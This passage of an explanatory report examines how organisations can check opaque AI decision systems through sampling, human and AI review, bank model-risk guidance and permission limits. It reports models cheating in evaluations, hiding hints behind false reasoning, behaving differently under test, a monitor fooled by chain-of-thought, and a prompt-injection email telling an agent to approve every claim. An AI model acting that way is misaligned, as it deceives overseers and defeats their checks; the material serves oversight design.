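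### When the arithmetic fails

A sample describes the system that made the sampled decisions, under the conditions of the time. If the integrator installs a new model, or the retailer rewrites the policy, the old sample says much less about tomorrow's decisions. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this ageing with a formula in which confidence declines exponentially:

Conf(t) ≈ Conf₀ · e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the check, t₀, and λ is the rate at which the evidence loses value. They suggest that a simple classifier in a stable setting may keep its approval for years, while an AI agent in a changing market may need a new check within weeks. They do not derive the formula from data, and they note that real declines are often sudden. A sudden drop fits the refund agent better, because a clean sample from November would have lost much of its value on the day the retailer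 extended the window to 60 days, even though nobody had changed the agent. The retailer should therefore draw a new sample after each change, not just once a quarter.

Unusual cases cause a different problem, because a random sample contains few of them. Suppose one claim in 100 concerns a gift that somebody else paid for, and the agent gets half of these wrong. That is 50 wrong decisions a day, all affecting the same kind of customer. The overall error rate is only 0.5%, so a sample of 300 claims has a 22% chance of containing no errors. The retailer can solve this by sampling gift claims separately, but only if it realises that gifts might cause trouble.

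The system's confidence does not help in finding such cases. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers showed pure static to an image-recognition system trained only on meaningful pictures. It labelled the patterns as robins, armadillos and peacocks, in one case with more than 99.5% certainty.

Errors that occur together are also easy to miss. Suppose the agent decides 900,000 claims in a 90-day quarter and makes only 400 mistakes, all of them wrongful refusals in one weekend. A random sample of 300 claims from the whole quarter would have about a seven in eight chance of including none of them. The organisation could truthfully report an average error rate below 1%, but that would not help the 400 customers. Human errors are usually more scattered. If 40 clerks handle the claims, one may misread a new policy, but they are unlikely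 to all misread it on the same weekend. When one agent handles every claim, its mistake affects every customer in the same position.

The sample should also consist of real decisions, since models may behave differently when they detect a test. Sampling works only if a reviewer can tell a right decision from a wrong one. If two experienced managers would disagree about a promotion, checking 300 promotions shows only how often the system's decisions match one manager's judgement.

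### Does accountability need an explanation?

Checking a sample of a system's outputs can show how often it is wrong but not why. Some researchers think organisations should not use a system for serious decisions unless people can see how it works.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models, which people can follow from input to result. One of her examples is an alternative to COMPAS, a secret score given to defendants in American courts. An algorithm searched the data for the best short list of rules and produced three. They predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which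 needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain at least one. A defendant can check the three rules against his own record and dispute them.

Rudin argues that a model need not be complex to be accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or income. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%. An understandable model helped more, because her team could see where the data were wrong and correct them.

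Rudin also rejects the popular compromise of using a second, simpler model to approximate the opaque one and explain its decisions. A perfect copy would make the original unnecessary, and a copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation in one case out of ten. She thinks ProPublica's journalists made this kind of mistake when they built a simple model of COMPAS that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. Her milder alternative is to require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

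The philosopher Alex John London took the other side in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons, meanwhile, harmed patients with radical mastectomies because of a convincing theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, which clinical trials later showed to be false. London concludes that careful testing of results matters more than an explanation, and that patients will suffer if hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to understand. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

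The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Rudin's ban applies only where an interpretable model is equally good, and London objects only to giving up accuracy. Both could prefer the three rules to COMPAS. They disagree about how often an organisation has to choose between accuracy and interpretability, and about what an explanation adds when a model has already been tested well.

A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the score to decide who needed urgent care would have put them in danger. The researchers preferred a simpler, less accurate model, in which they could see the asthma rule and change it. London replied that the original model had correctly predicted who dies under normal treatment, which is a different question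 from who needs urgent care, and that the remedy was to test a model on the decision it would support. That is fair, but people have to know which test to run, and using a model they can read is one way to find out.

The retailer can only partly adopt Rudin's alternative. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that interpretable models are hard to build for text and images. A list of three rules cannot make sense of a customer's email. But counting the days since a purchase does not need a language model, so the retailer could leave that to ordinary software. A bank that scores borrowers on income, debts and past repayments has much less excuse for an opaque model.

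Babic and colleagues think that a system can deserve trust without an explanation if it is reliable and people can justify its decisions. They separate the reason a decision-maker acted on from the reason that makes the decision right. Although nobody may ever know why the refund agent refused a claim, an employee can compare the refusal with the policy and tell the customer that she bought the kettle 70 days ago and the window is 60 days. Similarly, an American appeal court looks for legal errors and sound reasons without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives.

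Having an employee justify each refused claim would give most customers what they need. But an employee whose job is to justify a refusal will look for grounds to refuse, so the employee should decide the claim afresh and be free to pay it. Justifying decisions one at a time also doesn't reveal unequal treatment, which shows up only when someone compares many claims.

One of their examples also supports the other side. They imagine a simple, open formula for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients who understood the formula would trust it less, so understanding is not enough for trust. But they would be right to trust it less. If the formula were opaque, they might keep trusting it until somebody thought to compare patients by the cars they drove.

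The comparison with drugs has limits too. A pill's chemistry does not change after approval, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight. Babic and colleagues themselves say that people trust medicines largely because of the trials and regulators behind them. A refund agent has nothing comparable, so the aspirin example supports trusting an opaque system only after somebody has tested that system with similar care.

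Others take a position in between. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that approximate explanations may not reproduce a system's reasoning, but argue that such explanations can still make doctors more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed the arguments and found a convincing case against opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

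*The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations* (Price, 2025) gives the most useful test, which is the kind of interest at stake. Where procedural justice or democratic freedom is involved, people need to know why a decision was made. In much of medicine, they might reasonably accept less understanding in return for better results. A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, while a defendant or a rejected borrower also wants to dispute the grounds for the decision and can't do so without knowing them. The organisation always has to explain why it relied on the system, but it has to explain how the system reached a decision only where the person affected has a right to challenge the grounds. In those cases, a justification found afterwards may not be enough.

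### A rule for when to rely on the system

A workable rule is to let an opaque system decide alone only if the organisation can find its wrong decisions and undo them before they do serious harm. The organisation has to consider how bad an error can be, whether it can be reversed and whether it can be detected, because none of these is enough alone. A retailer can easily reverse a wrongly refused refund, for example, but a customer who never complains stays out of pocket unless the retailer finds the error itself.

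| Decision | Harm from an error | Can someone undo it? | How errors come to light | What the rule advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on unopened goods | Small | Yes, for weeks | At once | Let the agent decide |
| Refund that depends on a photograph | Small or moderate | Yes, if someone finds it | By sample | Let the agent decide up to a set amount, with regular samples |
| Loan application | Serious | Partly | Later, and only for accepted borrowers | Use an interpretable model, with a person handling disputes |
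| Scan for a tumour | Possibly fatal | Often not | Later, often too late | Use it alongside a doctor, after careful trials |
| Accusing a customer of fraud | Serious and lasting | Rarely in full | Hardly at all without an investigation | Do not let the system decide |

Under the rule, the case against relying on the system is clearest in the fraud row. If the refund agent marks a customer as a probable thief, the retailer may close her account, share her name with other shops or call the police, and an innocent customer may find it very hard to prove she is honest. The Post Office's treatment of its subpostmasters shows how much harm such an error can do. An investigator could use the agent's flag as a lead, but would need independent evidence before acting against anyone.

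The rule can also count against a system that is safe enough. Srivastava and Sah separate whether a system may operate from whether it deserves further funding, and a system can pass one test and fail the other. If the integrator changes the model every month and the retailer wants 3,000 clean checks each time, the checking takes 100 hours a month, which 10,000 claims a day can easily justify. At 100 claims a day, the retailer would have to recheck every decision and might as well let the clerks do the work.

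Refusing to use AI also has risks. Doctors miss tumours too, and a hospital that rejects a more accurate system because it is opaque will harm patients. Where somebody can check the results, the hospital should have the doctors and the system read the same scans and compare their errors. Where nobody can check either of them, this comparison is impossible, so there is no evidence that the system is better. The organisation should then leave the decision to a person, who may be no more accurate but can at least answer questions about it.

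## Does review by people, or by other AI systems, catch the errors?

Organisations that let an opaque system make decisions usually promise that somebody will review them, and for some systems the law requires it. The first obstacle is time. An employee at the retailer can read the record of a refund decision in about two minutes. Judging the claim afresh might take five, because they would also have to open the order, study the photograph and look through the customer's earlier messages. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 decisions a day would take 833 hours, or a full working day for 104 reviewers. Because claims also arrive at weekends, the retailer would need to employ about 146.

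If the organisation instead has five reviewers on duty each day, they can properly judge 480 cases, less than 5% of the total. If they have to approve every decision, they have about 14 seconds for each, which is only long enough to check that the form is complete.

The retailer can learn a good deal about the agent's error rate by reviewing a random 480 cases a day, but this prevents very little harm. If the agent makes 100 mistakes a day, about five will turn up in the sample, and the review won't help the customers affected by the other 95.

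### Rare errors and trusted machines

Reviewers may also overlook some of those five mistakes, because they are scattered among 475 correct decisions. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 contained one, they missed 30%. Judging a refund is a different task, but a reviewer who has found no errors for days is probably looking less hard too.

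Advice from a machine adds a second difficulty, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated system even when better evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

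Professionals do this too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to place breast scans in the standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
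|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, which had only five members, got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong. They could see the scans themselves, so they had what they needed to disagree.

Training people to be critical of AI may not be enough for them to catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others, although they were free to ignore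 the advice. The trial was small, and it does not show how the doctors would treat real patients.

These experiments use planted errors, so they show how people behave when the AI is wrong but give little evidence on whether a reviewer is worth having overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse, presumably because people overruled it in the wrong cases.

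For the refund agent, this suggests that a clerk's review will help more with a grieving customer's request for an exception than with counting the days since a purchase. But organisations usually adopt AI systems for work the systems do well, so human review often goes to the tasks where it helps least.

### Oversight on paper

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on government technology, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned decisions made by a machine alone, others required that officials be able to depart from its advice, and others required the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them assumed people could provide effective oversight, which the evidence did not support.

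Part of that evidence came from his own work with Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked people online to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss a court date, with the help of an algorithm's risk score. The participants did worse than the score alone and could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also pushed their predictions up for Black defendants and down for white ones, so involving people introduced a new bias.

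Green's second criticism was that requiring a named reviewer makes a doubtful system look safe, which helps an agency justify buying it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can point to the reviewer, who then becomes Elish's moral crumple zone. Green proposed that an agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that experiments support the planned kind of oversight. Under this proposal, the public would then have a chance to reject the plan.

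Four years later, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of this diagnosis but think organisations can design oversight that works. Their paper came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer who signs every form but prevents nothing does not count as effective. Overseers need enough understanding to see when to step in and enough control to do so. An organisation that makes them responsible without giving them both has only an illusion of control.

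Gaube and colleagues' framework separates three kinds of oversight that organisations often expect from one person. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects the AI's reading of one patient's scan. Someone else monitors the system's results over weeks for a decline in accuracy. A compliance officer checks that the hospital meets its legal duties and can require the developer to retrain the model. The framework assigns the search for unfair treatment of groups to the second person, so the retailer should not expect clerks who review single refusals to find it.

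Gaube and colleagues do not test the framework experimentally, and they list how to make oversight effective as an open question. An organisation that plans to rely on reviewers can get some evidence of how well they catch errors by mixing decisions it knows are wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they find. If the retailer's reviewers catch 12 of 20, a review that finds no errors is much weaker evidence that there are none than the manager may think.

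### A software company that doubled its output

Programmers have reviewed one another's work for decades, so software companies are a good place to see what happens to review when AI speeds up production. To change the company's code, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads before it joins the main code. The colleague may comment, ask for corrections or simply approve it.

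In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and analysed 196,212 pull requests. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

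| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

People commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so they had not become lazy, but the total had tripled and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer with 14 seconds per refund would also resort to approving without comment, though some of these approvals may follow a careful reading.

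The available measures do not show that more bad code got through. The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly. Programmers who had just merged AI-written code were also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the next week or two than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is little evidence about slower damage, because reversals miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, and the label that marked AI-written code may have been skewed towards safer changes.

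The result has at least two possible explanations. The human reviews that disappeared may never have caught many serious errors, or the AI reviewers that replaced them may have caught the same ones. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because the company introduced AI review while human review was declining. The case also comes from a single firm with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its productivity and quality figures may be better than other firms would see.

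The company measured success by accepted pull requests, which showed the speed-up but not the change in review. The retailer could make the same mistake by reporting "10,000 claims decided, all subject to human review" without counting how often a reviewer changed a decision. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which work may go through without a person reviewing it. The second recommendation matters more for a retailer that already knows it cannot review everything.

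### Why people bother to check

Unlike the students and radiologists in the experiments, the workers in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) faced clients afterwards. The paper draws on interviews with 27 workers from 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, including a law firm, shops and marketing agencies. All of them regularly used tools such as ChatGPT at work, mostly to draft material for customers.

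Many participants checked drafts because someone outside the business might challenge them. One sales manager found that the links an AI tool gave as sources led to missing pages. The answer seemed right, but the manager still had to find real sources "to defend what it has outputted". At the law firm, a librarian compared legislation with the official gazette in case Parliament had changed it, and a partner told the team to treat AI text only as a starting point. The head of research at a printing company would not let AI make financial decisions, though it could help with the analysis.

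A trainer in the power industry pointed out that people who use AI outside their own field "cannot review it". Abdulhamid and colleagues relied on what workers said they did, and did not measure how many errors the workers caught. The interviews took place between July and October 2023, when the tools were less capable and less familiar, and workers may have become less careful about checking as the output improved.

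An earlier experiment supports the finding. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their simulated aircraft again and told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer errors of automation bias than the others.

The retailer's reviewers are further from the customer than the Kenyan lawyers are. A reviewer who wrongly approves a refusal may never learn of the mistake, because the complaint goes to a different team. Overruling the agent takes an explanation and a few minutes, while approving takes one click. The retailer could send each upheld complaint back to the reviewer who approved the refusal and ask them to explain their decision. This would work only if reviewers had enough time to do the job well, because they would be answering for decisions they now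 have 14 seconds to consider.

### AI systems as reviewers

A second AI system doesn't get tired and can examine all 10,000 decisions. Suppose the agent gets 100 of them wrong, and an AI reviewer flags 80 of those along with 2% of the 9,900 correct ones. The retailer's staff then have 278 flagged cases to judge, which takes about 23 hours, or a day's work for three people. More than a quarter of the flagged cases are wrong, compared with one in a hundred of all the decisions. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why AI review is attractive even if it misses a fifth of the errors.

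The same reasoning applies to public bodies. American courts have rarely been able to judge an expert agency's technical decisions themselves, so they have focused on whether it kept a record and gave reasons. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could let judges, legislators and citizens query very large records cheaply. They could then test an agency's evidence and assumptions instead of only checking that a record exists. Caputo accepts that this proposal would need testing in each field.

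Some experimental evidence supports using AI to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise code that another model had written. The reviewing model found more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it found about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. The combination was useful here, perhaps because a person can often confirm a reported bug more easily than find it.

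An AI reviewer needs testing before anyone relies on it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the institute used one to find models that had cheated in its cybersecurity tests. The reviewer read each run in full and marked the runs and individual actions that broke the rules. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms and compared its results with cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much it missed. AISI still treats the resulting cheating rates as minimums, and staff read transcripts themselves before the institute publishes a model's capability results. AISI writes in its primer on monitoring that many such techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

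The main weakness is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. If the agent makes an error, the chance that it survives two reviewers is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two reviewers each miss 19% of errors and their misses are unrelated, about 3.6% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer misses every error the first missed, 19% get past both, the same as with one reviewer.

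Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the most accurate models also tended to share errors across companies. Using a reviewer model from a different supplier therefore helps less than it might seem to.

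Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they have the same information. In January the refund agent seems to have followed an example of a 30-day window in the integrator's instructions. An AI reviewer with the same instructions might have approved every wrong refusal, whichever company had trained it. A reviewer that saw only the returns policy and the order date would have had a much better chance of catching the errors.

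### When the explanation misleads the reviewer

Giving an AI reviewer more evidence, such as the agent's chain of thought, can make it miss more violations. In a British test, AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review records from a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the log of actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning, according to Exame.

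The result has serious limits. OpenAI published it in a system card that does not give the number of records or explain why the reviewer did worse. The violations took place in a simulation, and both models came from the same family. AISI could not compare reviewers from other companies because OpenAI temporarily limited which models could process the full reasoning. The rates also count only missed violations. A useful comparison would include false alarms, since a reviewer that flagged everything would miss nothing.

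One plausible explanation is that the reasoning text made the violations sound acceptable. In a separate experiment that Exame describes, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched planted hints. The models often did not mention the hint and wrote a false argument for the answer instead. A reviewer that judges whether an argument is convincing will sometimes approve a bad action because the argument for it is convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found a similar weakness in people, who were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

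Other tests found the opposite. Exame mentions research presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which reading the chain of thought exposed problems that the actions alone did not reveal. The reasoning probably helps reviewers when it reveals an intention but makes their review worse when it contains an excuse, and they cannot know in advance which to expect.

A deployer can have the AI reviewer judge the actions twice, first without the reasoning behind them and then with it, and send the case to a person if either review raises an alarm. The second review can catch problems that the first missed, but it cannot cancel an alarm that the first raised. Using both reviews produces more false alarms and takes about twice as much computing as using one.

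### Conditions for useful review

Human review protects best when reviewers know something the system does not, or are better at the task. They also need enough time per case and the power to change the decision. The retailer should send its five reviewers the claims that depend on a photograph or a request for sympathy, and keep a small random sample to measure errors nobody expected. On these claims, reviewers should decide before they see the agent's answer. This takes no longer than a proper review, and it removes the kind of suggestion that misled the radiologists.

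AI review is more useful when there are many decisions, when a wrong decision leaves some trace in the record, and when the retailer has tested the reviewer on known errors from its own claims. The reviewer needs information the agent did not use, and a person must confirm what it flags. Staff should also check some of the cases it passes, because otherwise the retailer would never learn what it misses.

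Review by people or by other AI systems doesn't help much if experts cannot agree on the right answer or if the harm happens before the review. An organisation can hold a refund for an hour while it is reviewed, but an agent that controls machinery or sends messages to thousands of people may do damage in seconds.

Even a modest review could have caught the January failure, provided that a clerk who knew about the Christmas extension was working on Saturday. If the agent wrongly refused 400 of the 20,000 claims it decided that weekend, the daily sample of 480 would have contained about ten of those refusals, and the clerk would have recognised the first one as a mistake.

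## Which internal controls work without knowing how the AI reasons?

While reviewers look for wrong decisions, other internal controls limit the damage a wrong decision can do, whatever led the AI to make it. If the retailer's payment system rejects every refund above $200, it will reject one of $5,000 whether the agent misread the policy, believed a fraudster or obeyed an instruction hidden in an email. Banks are a good place to study such controls because American supervisors told them for 15 years to understand their models, then had to decide what to ask about models that nobody fully understands.

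### The 2011 rules for bank models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It covers the models that banks use to grant credit, value investments and estimate losses. The guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Fed's letter, defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A bank can lose money because its model contains errors or because it uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

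The guidance tells banks to validate each model in three ways. Staff assess its conceptual soundness, meaning its design, its assumptions and the evidence for the variables it uses. They monitor it in use, partly by comparing it with other models. They also compare its predictions with what happened. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, a bank might ask why the length of time a borrower has lived at an address matters, check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones, and count the defaults a year later.

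The guiding principle is "effective challenge", in which objective people criticise a model. They need the competence to find faults, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get the model changed. The Fed and the OCC warned that the people who use a model often challenge it weakly, because they seldom question a result that benefits them. The refund agent's wrongful refusals save the retailer money, so a manager who would investigate a weekend of overpayments within the hour may not notice a weekend of refusals.

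This approach suits language models poorly. Nobody chose the variables on which a language model bases a refund decision, so nobody can defend the choice. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), asked for documents detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operates, and no integrator could write such documents for the refund agent. The guidance also called for a review of each model at least once a year, but a supplier may replace a language model several times in that time. The guidance's definition of a model fits badly too, since an agent often produces an action or a letter, whereas a bank model would produce an estimate.

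Under the 2011 guidance, however, a bank that could not see inside a vendor's model was expected to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly and seeing how far the output moves. The retailer can test its agent this way by resubmitting a claim with only the customer's name changed, or with only the purchase date moved from day 60 to day 61. Only the date change should affect the outcome. If the name change affects it, or the date change does not, the retailer knows that something is wrong, even if it does not know why.

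The guidance also covered models that a bank could not validate properly before using them. The bank had to tell its senior managers and add "compensating controls", such as limits on what the model was used for. In 2011 this procedure was an exception, but an organisation that uses an opaque agent has to treat it as normal.

### The gap in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three kinds of validation work, but puts less emphasis on evaluating the theory behind a model. The agencies accept that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. They wrote the guidance mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and will not criticise a bank just for departing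 from it.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical credit score but not an agent that can move customers' money. The agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of such systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin with the same date as the guidance.

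An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, approved of dropping rules that did not fit language models but warned against putting nothing in their place. Bank examiners would still ask how a bank tested and challenged its AI agents. The guidance's footnote partly answers this by telling banks to let their existing risk management decide the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

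### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls this technology "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for all AI. The framework has sixteen components under six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
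| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
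| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers while it keeps working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit |

The framework creates no new requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). An examiner who finds a serious problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that the bank must fix it. Since 2 November, examiners have been able to issue one only for a breach of the law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026). An examiner could therefore point out that a bank's agent has no spending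 limit, but could not order the bank to add one merely because the framework suggests it. Existing laws on lending, payments and consumer protection still apply.

The OCC grades risk by the consequences of a failure and how much the system can do on its own, and gives little weight to how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework includes four illustrative tiers. The last column of the table below applies them to the retailer, which the OCC does not supervise.

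| Tier | Typical profile | OCC's examples | Similar work at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts with full or partial autonomy, large impact, hard to reverse | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions | Agent pays refunds with no prior approval |
| 2, high | Acts or strongly influences a decision while a person watches and can step in | AI-assisted underwriting, messages to customers | Agent sends customers its decisions while a clerk monitors them |
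| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, and the result is reversible | Summaries for credit memos | Agent drafts a decision for a clerk |
| 4, low | Takes no action and sees no customer or financial data | General questions from employees | Chatbot helps staff to word a notice |

Steptoe lists seven factors that examiners may consider when they choose a tier: the consequences of a decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance (who built the system). Only explainability concerns the reasons for an output, so a bank can judge the other six without any insight into the model's reasoning. Even for explainability, the OCC asks whether the bank can trace an output to a reason good enough for its legal duties, such as telling a rejected borrower why, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As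 A Compliance Risk* (2026).

The same tool can fall into different tiers depending on how it is used. The OCC puts general help with writing code in Tier 4, but help with changes to internal code or data access in Tier 2. A retailer that raises its agent's limit from $200 to $2,000 has changed the risk without changing the model, and should assess the risk again. The method's weakness is its reliance on someone foreseeing the consequences. The OCC gives no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier, so two examiners could grade the same agent differently.

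Two general standards cover similar ground for any organisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023, which sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for a management system, including policies, named roles, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets them. The US Treasury has a version of the NIST framework for financial companies, which starts with a questionnaire about how far the company has adopted AI. Companies that have no list of their AI uses will struggle to apply this version, according to FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook*.

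NIST and ISO help an organisation choose its controls systematically, while the OCC's tiers help it decide where strong controls matter most. None of them sets how much the refund agent may pay out in an hour, so the retailer has to work out that limit itself.

### Permissions and separation of duties

The refund agent needs to look up an order, read the returns policy, reply to the customer and issue a refund. It does not need to change a customer's address, open the orders of people who have not written in, edit the policy or delete a record. If its account lacks those powers, it cannot use them, however faulty its reasoning. The retailer can also allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and only up to the price paid, so that a thief who never bought anything cannot get money by deceiving the agent.

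Limits of this kind have to be in the software around the agent. An instruction such as "never refund more than $200" is more text for the model to interpret, and a model that misread a 60-day window can misread that too. A payment system that rejects larger amounts does not depend on the model's interpretation. The retailer should apply the limit to each order and each customer, because if it applies only to each payment, the agent might settle a $600 claim in three payments of $200.

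The OCC suggests that banks describe an agent's permitted use in testable terms. The law firm Mayer Brown's guide to the framework, *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), gives the example of a customer service agent that may answer questions about accounts but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability. The OCC adds that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the retailer's refund agent gives an upset customer a $20 voucher that nobody planned for. The customer is happy and the cost is trivial, but the retailer has learned that its agent can spend money in a way that no limit covers.

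Separation of duties is an older control that prevents any one person from both starting and approving a transaction. The agent that decides refunds should not be able to raise its own limits or alter the records of its work. The employee who edits the returns policy should need a colleague's approval before the agent uses the new text. That step would have given someone a reason to retest the agent when the returns window went from 30 days to 60.

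Separation also helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A customer's email might contain a line telling the system to approve every claim from that address. The retailer can have one AI system read the email and fill in a form with the order number, the reason and the condition of the goods, while a second system, which never sees the email, decides the claim. The attacker can still lie on the form but can't give instructions to the system that decides. Two copies of one model are a poor substitute for two independent people, though, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

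### The loss ceiling

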